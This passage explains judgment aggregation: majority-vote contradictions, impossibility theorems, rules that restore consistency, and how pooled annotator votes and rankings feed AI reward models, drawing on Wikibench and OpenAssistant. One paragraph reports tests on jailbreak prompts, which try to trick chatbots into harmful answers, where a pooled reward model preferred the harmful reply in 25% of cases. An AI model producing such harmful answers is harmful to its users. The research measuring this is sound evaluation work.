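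If more than half the voters make one judgment and more than half make another, at least one voter makes both. Since each voter is consistent, those two judgments can't conflict. The majority's judgments are therefore consistent if every inconsistent set of judgments includes two that conflict with each other. But if three judgments conflict only when taken together, three voters can each reject a different one, and the majority then accepts all three by two votes to one.

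The three replies are an unsafe set of examples under the policy, but they become safe if the forum drops it and keeps only the fault points' guarantee that anyone who accepts C also accepts A and B. The remaining clashes, accepting C while rejecting A and accepting C while rejecting B, each involve only two judgments. Majority voting can't produce either clash, because the majority that accepts C also accepts A and B.

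Many natural collections are safe. If a forum ranks twenty replies from mildest to harshest, and everyone who accepts a reply also accepts all the milder ones, every clash is between two replies, one accepted and a milder one rejected. Median scores also preserve this kind of link. If every voter gives C at least as many fault points as A, C's median is at least as high as A's.

Ruling out clashes among more judgments requires a higher vote threshold. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), if the largest minimally inconsistent set has *k* members and there are *n* voters, a rule is consistent if it adopts a judgment only when it gets more than *n* − *n*/*k* votes. That is more than two-thirds of the votes for the forum's policy, and more than nine-tenths for a clash among ten judgments. A higher threshold also leaves more replies without a verdict either way.

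### Six conditions that clash

Dietrich and List prove a theorem that covers both votes and scores. Its conditions are as follows.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universality | The rule gives a result for every combination of consistent ballots. |
| Collective rationality | The result is collectively consistent. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who submits which ballot. |
| Pairwise neutrality | When voters split between two complete ballots, the rule favours neither. If a certain group of supporters can carry one ballot against the other, the same group could carry the other ballot. |
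| Issuewise independence | The result for each item depends only on the votes or scores for that item. |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a voter switches to the complete ballot that the group has already adopted, the result stays the same. |

No rule meets all six conditions if the items have a minimally inconsistent set with more than two members (Theorem 1). The forum's replies show how the conditions conflict when there are three voters.

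If the rule adopts a ballot in some vote and the other voters then switch to it one at a time, the result stays the same by monotonicity. The rule therefore adopts that ballot when everyone casts it. By pairwise neutrality, the same is true of every other ballot. By independence, whenever all the members agree on a single reply, the group's decision on that reply must match theirs.

Next, suppose one voter's ballot could beat a rival ballot cast by two voters. If one of those two switched to the winning ballot, that ballot would still win by monotonicity, now with two votes to one. But anonymity and neutrality require the remaining lone voter's ballot to win, since a lone voter's ballot won before. This is a contradiction, so one voter can't beat two.

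Now suppose two voters accept only A and the third rejects everything. Their ballots differ only on A, so the group must adopt one of the two ballots, and it has to be the pair's. Two votes are therefore enough to accept A. The same argument shows that two votes are enough to accept or reject B. By independence, this holds whatever the voters think of the other replies.

For C, suppose two voters accept only A and the third accepts everything. The group accepts A unanimously and rejects B by two votes to one, so under the policy it must reject C. By independence, two votes against C are then always enough to reject it. The forum's actual vote has two votes for A, two for B and two against C, so the rule must accept A and B but reject C, which violates the policy.

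Familiar rules avoid the impossibility result by violating different conditions. Majority voting and the median rule violate collective rationality, and a dictatorship violates anonymity. If the forum accepts a reply only when everyone accepts it, the verdicts always follow the policy, but the rule favours rejection and so isn't neutral. Adopting the complete ballot that most voters submit violates independence.

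The mean violates monotonicity. If half the voters give a reply 10 and the other half give it 20, the mean is 15, but if one voter then moves from 10 to 15 to match it, the mean rises. The mean also violates collective rationality when the constraints aren't linear. When they are linear and the combined score can be a fraction, the mean meets the other five conditions. This is an advantage of scores over votes, but it applies only to averaging and not to the median. The mean is also open to manipulation, because Dietrich and List prove that this is true of any rule without monotonicity or independence.

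They regard the other four conditions as hard to abandon. Independence is easier to question on its own merits. When a panel estimates GDP, its members' views on output per worker and the number of workers are clearly relevant, but independence requires the panel to ignore them.

The problem gets worse when the policy itself is put to the vote. In Mongin's case, the judges vote on the legal rule as well as on the facts and the outcome. Chains of reasoning then connect every judgment to every other, each step taking some other judgments as given. Mongin reports a theorem that, for questions linked this way, a voting rule must be a dictatorship if it is independent, respects unanimity, never counts extra support for a judgment against it, and always gives complete, consistent results. The theorem does not assume anonymity or neutrality. Requiring unanimity to accept worked when everyone took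 the policy for granted, but it no longer helps here.

### How often contradictions occur

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how often majority voting on A, B and C would break the policy. The model draws each voter's ballot independently from the same population. The four percentages in the table are the shares of that population who accept both A and B, only A, only B, and neither.

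| Population | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30, 25, 25, 20 | 11% | 32% | 71% | 99.9% |
| 24, 27, 25, 24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 55, 20, 20, 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 22% | 62% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

With three voters, a contradiction occurs only when one accepts both A and B, one accepts only A and one accepts only B. Six of the 4³ = 64 equally likely combinations of ballots meet this condition, which gives the first figure, 9.4%.

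A forum with 100 separate trios like this one, 11 voters and evenly spread opinions would therefore produce about 22 contradictions on average. Adding voters may not reduce that number. In the second row, 55% of the population accept A and 55% accept B, but only 30% accept both. A larger vote matches these shares more closely, so a contradiction becomes more certain. In the fourth row, most people accept both replies, so a large vote is almost always consistent.

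The same thing can happen when there is a correct answer. Suppose A and B are both acceptable, and each voter has a 60% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the other. Only 36% of voters will then accept both, so a large group will almost certainly accept A and B and reject C. To avoid this, voters must judge each reply correctly more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half). If C combined five faults instead of two, the threshold would be about 87%.

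Dietrich and List prove that contradictions vanish in large groups of independent voters who are reliable on every item. This is consistent with List's result, because voters who are right 60% of the time on each of A and B are right only 36% of the time on C, so they aren't reliable on every item.

List's assumption that voters judge A and B independently probably exaggerates the problem for many communities. A tolerant member is likely to accept both replies, and a strict one is likely to reject both. List notes that this kind of dependence makes contradictions much rarer.

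In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let each voter have different probabilities of casting each ballot, and study the worst-case probability of a contradiction. As the group grows, this probability is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, or stays above a fixed level. For example, it shrinks exponentially if every voter has between a 64% and a 70% chance of accepting both A and B, with the remaining chance spread evenly over the other ballots.

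Data on real votes are scarce, partly because many of the classic cases come from courts and other private, high-stakes settings, as Liu and Xia point out. Chilton and Tingley (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law*, cite John Rogers's 1996 estimate that the method of counting may have changed the result in well over 100 American cases, including 20 or 30 in the Supreme Court. Chilton and Tingley still think the paradox may be rare.

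List also cites a study of three related environmental proposals on a 1990 ballot in California. Voters passed two and defeated the third, but less than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. Majority votes taken one at a time can therefore produce a set of results that few people agree with. The results in this case were still consistent, since no fourth question depended on the other three.

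### Whether verdicts add up to a rule

A community may vote on examples one at a time and hope that its verdicts will guide moderators or train a system. The moderators or the system must then infer what rule the verdicts imply, much as lower courts do with appellate decisions.

In *Constructing Legal Rules on Appellate Courts*, Lax (2007) represents every possible case as a point in a space, and a legal rule as a division of that space into cases with different outcomes. For example, if three judges think dangerous driving begins at 60, 70 and 80 miles per hour, a majority vote on each case produces a limit of 70. Lax shows that a rule reflecting the majority's preferences exists more generally, and that there can be a median rule even when no judge is the median.

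The resulting rule can be more complicated than any voter's. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) discusses a set of four points, which on the forum could be replies that contain a joke, a correction, both or neither. Each voter uses a linear rule, which gives jokes and corrections each a weight and accepts a reply if the total weight of what it contains reaches a threshold.

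| | Neither | Correction only | Joke only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Second voter | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| Third voter | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Majority | reject | accept | accept | reject |

The majority accepts a reply if it contains exactly one of the two features. No linear rule can do this, because the totals for "joke only" and "correction only" add up to the same number as the totals for "both" and "neither", so the accepted pair can't both reach the threshold while the rejected pair both fall short. A more flexible system could learn the pattern, but none of the voters believes in that rule. If the voters instead reported their weights and thresholds as numbers, the forum could average them and get another linear rule.

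Landa and Lax (2009), in *Legal Doctrine on Collegial Courts*, ask whether we can expect courts with several judges to produce a meaningful rule. They find that deciding as a group affects how coherent, determinate and complex legal doctrine is, and give conditions under which these effects arise. They also connect this problem, in which judges favour different rules, with the doctrinal paradox, in which judges apply one fixed rule and disagree about the case.

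*Explaining legal inconsistency* (Duck-Mayr, 2022) shows that a court's policy can also become inconsistent when judges explain rules in more abstract terms than they use to decide cases. The forum would run this risk if it turned its first two verdicts into the guidelines "blunt criticism is acceptable" and "unrequested advice is acceptable". A moderator applying both guidelines would naturally accept reply C, which the majority rejected.

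Training the voters to be more consistent may not solve the problem. In *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts*, Miller and Rachmilevitch (2024) study judges whose rankings may be circular and prove that no rule meeting Arrow's main conditions can guarantee that the group becomes more rational whenever its members do. The forum's three voters are a simple example of how little individual consistency guarantees, since each of them is already perfectly consistent.

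### Checking for contradictions

Before anyone votes, an organiser can write down the agreed constraints and look for possible clashes among three or more judgments. Policies of the form "this is acceptable exactly when those two are" can create such clashes. If every clash involves only two judgments, majority voting gives consistent results that need no further check. Trying every combination of verdicts soon becomes impractical as the list of linked examples grows.

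After the vote, the organiser can test the majority verdicts against each constraint. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls a set of ballots *majority-consistent* if the majority verdicts pass this test. An unsafe collection can still pass if voters happen to agree enough.

This test works only if the forum voted on all the linked replies. A forum that votes on A and B but never on C won't see a contradiction, just as a court that votes only on the outcome won't see how its judges divide on the issues. List gives an exact test for this situation when the number of voters is odd. The policy fails if more than half the voters accept A, more than half accept B, and fewer than half accept both.

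The separate totals for A and B may not be enough to work out whether a majority accepts both. If 60% accept A and 60% accept B, the share who accept both could be anything from 20% to 60%. The organiser therefore needs to keep each person's complete ballot. The totals are enough if the percentages for A and B add up to more than 150, because more than half the voters must then accept both, and the majority verdict on C will follow the policy.

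Complete ballots don't exist when different people judge different replies, as often happens when a company collects ratings for a chatbot. The organiser can then ask a random sample of voters to judge both A and B, and use their answers to estimate the share of voters who accept both. If that share is close to half, the sample has to be large to show whether it is above or below half.

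## Procedures that restore consistency and what they cost

If the forum keeps its policy that C is acceptable exactly when A and B both are, it needs a rule that can't return a contradiction. Such rules often produce ties with three voters, so suppose the forum has grown to seven.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | accept | accept | accept |
| Two voters | accept | reject | reject |
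| Two voters | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes to accept | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Majority voting still accepts A and B and rejects C. Only four sets of verdicts follow the policy: accept all three replies, only A, only B, or none. Any consistent rule must produce one of these sets, so it must go against the majority on at least one reply.

### Voting on the premises

A *premise-based rule* takes votes on some basic items and derives the rest from the results. If the forum treats A and B as the premises, it accepts each by five votes to two. Under the policy, the forum must then accept C, even though four of the seven voters reject it.

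This rule violates issuewise independence, because the verdict on C depends on votes about other replies. Suppose the two voters who accept only B rejected everything instead. Nobody's vote on C would change, but B would lose by four votes to three, and the forum would reject C.

In return, the forum can give reasons for its verdicts. Of the four voters who reject C, two object to the advice and the other two to the bluntness, and each objection is a minority view.

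*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* points out that the rule can even overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose three people each think a different one of three replies is good enough for a handbook. They all agree that at least one reply is good enough. But each reply loses by two votes to one, so under the rule none is good enough.

The result also depends on which items serve as premises. If the forum votes on A and C instead, it accepts A and rejects C, so it must reject B, which five of the seven voters accept. The choice of premises affects scores too. Dietrich and List suggest taking the median score for each premise and calculating the other scores from those medians. In their GDP example, a panel that uses output per worker and the number of workers as premises keeps the median output of €106,000 per worker. With GDP and the number of workers as premises, it would get about €111,500 per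 worker.

Dietrich and List therefore recommend the rule mainly for problems with a clear division between basic and derived items, which may be missing when the subject is an economy or a climate. The forum has this division because C combines the faults of A and B, but an archive of real conversations may not have it.

To compute the rule, the organiser only has to count the votes on the premises and apply the policy. It suits a forum that must explain its verdicts, but a voter who cares mainly about C may gain by misreporting their view of A or B.

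A forum that only needs a verdict on C could vote on C alone and reject it by four votes to three. This *conclusion-based* procedure avoids the contradiction by leaving A and B undecided, so it gives up completeness.

### Choosing the closest consistent verdicts

A *distance-based rule* picks the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the voters' sets. The distance is usually the Hamming distance, the number of items on which two sets differ. The table shows the totals across the seven voters.

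| Verdicts | Three who accept all | Two who accept only A | Two who accept only B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Accept only A | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| Accept only B | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| Accept none | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

The forum accepts all three replies. The contradictory majority verdicts would have had a total of 7, and overruling a majority adds its winning margin to that total. The majority against C won by one vote, while those for A and B each won by three, so the rule overrules the majority against C. In general, the rule restores consistency by overruling the majorities with the smallest combined margin, and it overrules none if the verdicts are already consistent.

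This rule also violates issuewise independence. If the two voters who accept only B rejected everything instead, the majority verdicts would be consistent, and the forum would reject C even though no vote on C had changed.

*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists several names for this rule, including "median rule". The name makes sense because, for a single score, the median is the value with the smallest total distance from the votes.

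The rule can also repair scores. Suppose the seven voters give the same fault points as their counterparts in the original example: 1, 1 and 2 from those who accept everything, 1, 5 and 6 from those who accept only A, and 5, 1 and 6 from those who accept only B. The medians are 1, 1 and 6, which don't add up. The closest scores that do are 1, 1 and 2, so all three replies pass. The means, about 2.1, 2.1 and 4.3, already add up, but applying the pass mark to them still gives contradictory verdicts.

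Ties are one drawback of the distance-based rule. With the original three voters, accepting all, accepting only A and accepting only B each give a total distance of 4, so the forum needs a tie-break. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* shows the same tie in the equivalent court case.

Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that counting the items on which two voters differ can count one disagreement twice. A voter who accepts everything and a voter who accepts only B differ on A and C, but since both accept B, their disagreement about C follows from their disagreement about A. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. By that measure, the totals for the original three voters are 2 for accepting all, 3 for only A, 3 for only B and 4 for none, which breaks the tie.

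The forum could also choose the verdicts that minimize the distance to the most dissatisfied voter. The Stanford entry gives the example of three friends choosing a birthday present. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. Minimizing the total distance means giving both, which disappoints the third friend twice, while minimizing the largest distance means giving only one, so that each friend is disappointed once. For the forum's seven voters, this second method produces a tie between accepting all, accepting only A and accepting only B.

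With 20 basic replies, there are over a million possible sets of verdicts. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that finding the closest set is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. The proof also suggests a practical approach, in which an organiser writes the verdicts as 1s and 0s and the policy as inequalities, then gives the problem to standard optimization software.

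Umberto Grandi's average-voter rule, a substitute that takes less computation, chooses only among the ballots people submitted. The result is always consistent because each ballot is, but the rule may miss a better compromise that nobody proposed. In the example, it also accepts all three replies.

A distance-based rule is better when no reply is more basic than the others and the aim is to overrule as few of the forum's votes as possible.

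### Voting in sequence

The forum could also vote on the replies in a fixed order and let earlier verdicts bind later ones. If it starts with C, it rejects C by four votes to three. It then accepts A by five to two and must reject B, because accepting both A and B would commit it to accepting C.

| Order of votes | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | accept all |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | accept only A |
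| B, C, A or C, B, A | accept only B |

The same ballots produce three different results. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that no voting method avoids this problem entirely if it accepts all consistent ballots, treats voters alike and always reaches a complete set of verdicts. Sequential voting gives up issuewise independence and gives power to whoever sets the order.

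List describes several situations in which it makes sense to give earlier decisions priority. The earlier questions may be more basic, the law may require following precedent, or reversing a decision may cost too much. For instance, a government that has promised low taxes may have to reject spending it would have approved if the spending decision had come first.

A growing archive works this way even if nobody planned it. Once the forum has published its verdicts on A and C and moderators have acted on them, the policy determines the verdict on B.

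A forum with no reason to decide questions in a particular order can use the votes to set the order. The ranked agenda rule adopts the judgments with the most support first and skips any that would contradict ones already adopted. If five members vote to accept A, five to accept B and four to reject C, the forum accepts A and B, and therefore C. This rule always keeps the judgment with the largest majority, whereas a distance-based rule may overrule that judgment to keep several with smaller majorities.

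Sequential voting requires only counting votes and checking, before each vote, whether earlier verdicts already settle the question. This check is easy for the forum's policy but can be hard when the constraints are complicated.

### Voters who can be lined up

Majority voting sometimes needs no repair because the voters' disagreements follow a pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls a set of ballots *unidimensionally aligned* if the voters can be placed in a line so that, for every item, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it.

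Suppose three of the seven voters accept everything, two accept only A and two accept nothing. They are aligned in that order. The middle voter accepts only A, and so does the majority. In general, when voters are aligned, the majority on each item includes the middle voter. The majority verdicts therefore match that voter's ballot, which is consistent. With an even number of voters, every majority includes both middle voters, and any item on which those two disagree is a tie.

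The forum's actual voters can't be arranged in a line so that, for each of A, B and C, supporters are on one side and opponents on the other. To separate them on both A and B, the two voters who accept only A would have to be at one end and the two who accept only B at the other. The three who accept everything would then be in the middle, with opponents of C on both sides.

Alignment allows one voter to be more lenient than another on some propositions and less lenient on others. In one of List's examples, which has five people, those who accept one proposition are at the left end and those who accept another are at the right end. Dietrich and List use a stricter condition, *comonotonicity*, which requires that, for any two voters, one scores every item at least as high as the other does. Median scores are then consistent too, because one voter has the middle score on every item.

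These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If one of the forum's two voters who accept only A accepted everything instead, the majority would accept all three replies. These verdicts are consistent, even though the voters still couldn't line up.

The forum gives up universality if it relies on alignment, because the guarantee no longer covers every combination of consistent ballots. Alignment is plausible when people differ mainly in how strict they are. It fails in the example because the voters disagree about two separate things, bluntness and advice. A forum can check whether the ballots it receives are aligned, but it can't require members to vote that way.

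### Questions of fact

The question of whether a reply contains a false statement has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether it is too blunt. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem applies to questions with a correct answer. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time in a group of seven and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

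Theorem 4 of Dietrich and List extends Condorcet's result to scores and linked items. Under the theorem, if voters are competent on every item, including C, medians become reliable and contradictions disappear in large groups.

Suppose each voter judges A and B independently and is right about each 60% of the time. The premise-based rule is then better at accepting C when it is acceptable, but a direct vote on C can be better at rejecting it when it isn't. If A and B are both acceptable, and C therefore is too, seven people accept C 50% of the time with the premise-based rule and only 22% of the time with a direct vote. With 101 people, the figures are about 96% and less than 1%. If A is acceptable and B isn't, seven people correctly reject C 79% of the time with the premise-based rule and 94% of the time with a direct vote.

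Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". Voters aren't equally competent, but this matters least, since a group can still approach certainty if its members are competent on average. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because people talk to one another, rely on the same evidence and work in the same conditions. For example, a convincing but false citation could mislead every annotator at once.

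Treating such shared influences as part of the situation that voters face can restore independence. Given the false citation, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But most voters are probably wrong in that situation, so they are no longer competent in every situation.

Theorem 5 makes the weaker assumption that voters *tend* to be competent. For example, they may be right only 30% of the time in some situations, as long as situations in which they are right 70% of the time are at least as likely. Larger groups are then still more accurate, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%.

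Suppose 80% of replies are straightforward and 20% are misleading, and each voter is right 70% of the time on the straightforward ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Overall, a single voter is right 62% of the time and the majority in a group of seven is right 72% of the time. Adding voters can't raise this above 80%, because the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong on misleading replies. So the theorem no longer guarantees consistency, even for a very large group.

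### Giving reliable voters more weight

If some annotators are more accurate than others, counting their votes equally wastes information. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved that, for a yes-or-no question with independent voters, the best rule gives a voter who is right with probability *p* a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, and someone who is right half the time gets no weight.

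An organiser can estimate each annotator's reliability by mixing in questions with known answers, or from past votes alone. The second method takes the majority answers as a first guess, weights each annotator's votes by how often they agree with those answers, recalculates the answers, and repeats.

The second method can treat an unusual opinion as carelessness. If most members like blunt criticism, a careful member who dislikes it will look unreliable and lose influence. This may be acceptable for questions of fact, but on questions of taste it discounts a minority's views. Weighting also gives up anonymity, because the result depends on who casts which vote.

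Weighting members' votes by reliability does not ensure consistency either. In the forum's vote, each of the seven members agrees with exactly two of the three majority verdicts, so an organiser who estimated reliability from these votes alone would give everyone the same weight, and the contradiction would remain.

### Discussing examples on Wikipedia

Voters can also talk before the group settles on a verdict, as in *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a system that lets Wikipedia editors label changes to articles. They label whether a change damages the article and whether the person who made it acted in good faith. The editors can use these labels to test the AI tools that look for vandalism. An earlier system, Wikilabels, assigned each change to one person working alone.

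Wikibench records an *individual label* from each editor, including whether the editor has low confidence in it, and one *primary label* for the group. The first individual label becomes the primary label, and anyone can then change it or start a discussion. Wikibench notifies earlier labellers of changes and lists the cases with the most disagreement. The researchers chose not to set the primary label by majority vote because of Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

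Twelve editors used the system for a week and labelled 757 changes. Under the primary labels, 61% of these were damaging and 48% were in bad faith. At least two editors labelled 57% of all the changes, and 79% of those added while all twelve were active. The researchers had asked each person for at least 50 labels. Everyone exceeded this, and half contributed more than three times that number.

The researchers checked the results on 90 changes that already had labels from Wikilabels, and Wikibench's labels differed on 33 of them. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing the earlier labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. This supports the claim that Wikibench reflects what editors conclude after discussion. But the group was small and used a process similar to the one being tested, so the agreement doesn't show that discussion finds better answers than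 a vote would.

Some disagreements arose because an editor lacked information. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a coffee product until a colleague from Singapore noted that the company logo made the picture a copyright violation. Other disagreements were about what the labels meant. Editors disagreed over whether adding too many links damages an article, then realized they had no shared definition of damage. They wrote one, under which a change that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging.

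Editors remained divided over other changes, such as one that split a link in two. Some thought it broke the style guidelines, and others thought it made the text easier to read. Kuo and colleagues use the editors' confidence to interpret such disagreements. The case is probably ambiguous if the editors have little confidence, but if they are confident, they probably have different standards. An organiser could check this before weighting annotators by reliability, to avoid treating a different standard as an error.

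The Wikibench labels also changed which AI tool looked better. A newer vandalism detector had outperformed an older one in almost all scenarios when its developers tested both on records of which changes editors had undone. On the Wikibench labels, the older tool did better, giving a damaging change a higher risk score than a harmless one in 84% of random pairs, compared with 79% for the newer tool. Editors undo changes for many reasons besides damage, so the records were a poor substitute for asking them which changes were damaging.

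Condorcet's theorem assumes that people judge independently, but they no longer do once they have heard one another's arguments in a discussion. One participant worried that "the small guys" would follow respected editors, since everyone could see who had chosen which label. Wikibench's labelling tool reduces this risk by showing a disagreement only after an editor has submitted a label, but editors who label from a change's own page can see everyone else's labels first.

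The forum could settle its contradiction through a similar process. Members might persuade one another about C or decide to drop the policy. But Wikibench editors settle each primary label separately, so they have to notice for themselves when the labels on linked examples conflict.

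## Ranking rival answers to the same prompt

When several replies to one post all pass, accept-or-reject votes don't show which is best, so the forum can ask each member to rank them. A ranking is a set of linked yes-or-no judgments. Anyone who ranks replies P, Q and R must decide whether P is better than Q, Q better than R, and R better than P, and can't answer yes to all three. This constraint causes the same trouble as the one set by the forum's policy on blunt criticism and unrequested advice.

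### A cycle with three voters

Here are the rankings from the earlier discussion of Arrow's theorem, written as judgments.

| | P over Q? | Q over R? | R over P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who ranks PQR | yes | yes | no |
| Voter who ranks QRP | no | yes | yes |
| Voter who ranks RPQ | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever reply the forum picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other reply. So there is no *Condorcet winner*, a reply that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the lack of a Condorcet winner always implies a cycle. A cycle can also occur among replies ranked below a Condorcet winner, but that doesn't matter if the forum only wants the best reply.

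If three voters rank three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) produce a cycle. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, with three voters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows. Real voters usually agree more than random ones, which makes cycles rarer.

### What each way out gives up

Arrow's theorem implies that any way of dealing with cycles must give up something.

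| Way out | What the forum gives up |
|---|---|
| Publish the pairwise majorities as they are | A proper ranking, because the results may be circular |
| Let one moderator's ranking decide | The ban on dictators |
| Always list the oldest reply first | Respect for unanimity, because everyone may prefer a newer reply |
| Rely on voters having single-peaked preferences along one line | A result for every possible set of rankings |
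| Use the Borda count, ranked pairs or a similar rule | Independence, because the order of two replies can depend on where voters place a third |
| Choose a reply by lottery | A fixed ranking |

Collecting scores avoids the theorem, but only if voters share a scale.

A lottery suits a chatbot better than it suits a handbook, because a chatbot can give different answers to different people. One such rule, maximal lotteries, sets the probabilities so that no other reply would be expected to win a majority vote against the reply drawn. In the three-voter cycle, each reply gets a probability of one third. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, amounts to this rule.

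Most practical voting rules give up independence.

### Ranked pairs step by step

Nicolaus Tideman's *ranked pairs* method accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Suppose four members rank three answers PQR, three rank them QRP and two rank them RPQ. Q beats R by 7 to 2, P beats Q by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third, which would complete a cycle, so the final ranking is PQR.

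| Step | Majority preference | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q over R | 7 to 2 | keep |
| 2 | P over Q | 6 to 3 | keep |
| 3 | R over P | 5 to 4 | skip |

The first two steps put P above Q and Q above R, so putting R above P would complete the cycle. The forum therefore ranks the replies P, Q, R and overrules the five members who prefer R to P. This is the ranked agenda rule from the previous section, applied to pairs of replies.

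Suppose all nine members now move Q to the bottom of their rankings without changing their minds about P and R. The cycle disappears and R moves above P, which is the failure of independence in the table.

Ranked pairs can't settle the original three-voter cycle without a tie-break, because all three majorities are two to one. The cycle is symmetrical, so no rule that treats voters alike and replies alike can choose a single winner except at random.

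### OpenAssistant

In 2023 the volunteer project OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs to prepare training data for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings, from over 13,500 volunteers. People wrote all but 8,576 of the messages. The volunteers filled in several kinds of ballot.

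| Ballot | What the project did with it |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, such as "spam" or "hate speech" | Removed messages that several people marked as spam, and sent other problems to moderators |
| Five-point scales for quality, creativity, politeness and other traits | Stored the scores with the messages for later analysis |
| Rankings of replies to the same message | Merged them into one order, trained reward models on it, and selected top-ranked conversations for training |

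So the project had scores, but trained its reward models on rankings. Those models then produced scores of their own.

The project changed its settings over time. The settings listed in the paper require three rankings per message and allow at most two replies to each message. Two replies cannot form a cycle, so under these settings ranked pairs follows the majority.

Training with the reward models raised one chatbot's rating in head-to-head comparisons from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, not by the chatbot being trained. The researchers didn't test other ways of merging the rankings, so the results don't show whether ranked pairs helped.

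The merging rule also could not correct for who took part. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small group of very active users supplied much of the data. The project, which has since ended, released its data and code under a permissive licence, though the team recommended its models only for academic research.

### Turning rankings into scores

The Borda count gives each reply a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model* instead, which assumes that a reply with score *x* beats one with score *y* with probability

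e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^*y*).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely.

A fully flexible reward model ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data that cover all pairs equally. When the scores fit the data best, each reply's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. A reply with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins, which is the Borda order.

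That order can contradict a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. The last row adds the Bradley–Terry scores that fit their rankings best, with blue set to 0.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | first | second | third |
| Three people | second | third | first |
| Borda points | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.31 | −1.24 | 0 |

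Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first and blue would win without green. Red gains from beating green on every ballot, while blue beats green on only three. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the Borda count as favouring consensus options in this way. A forum might reasonably want that for a handbook that everyone has to accept. But developers who pool comparisons and fit a reward model get the Borda count whether or not they meant to choose it.

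The result also depends on which pairs the data include. In the three-voter cycle, the model ranks P first if the data compare only P with Q and Q with R, but ranks Q first if they compare only Q with R and R with P. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a key limitation of the standard method.

Pooling can also hide that people were judging different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both sets of comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The researchers then had a model predict a range of scores for each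 reply and judged replies by the low end of the range, which penalizes replies that divide annotators. With this method, the harmful answer scored higher for 13% of the prompts, and accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68% to 66%.

### When everyone agrees and the scores don't

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give any reply any score. In practice a reward model must also score replies nobody has judged, so it has to work from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They test two requirements:

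- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter ranks one reply above another, its score must be higher.
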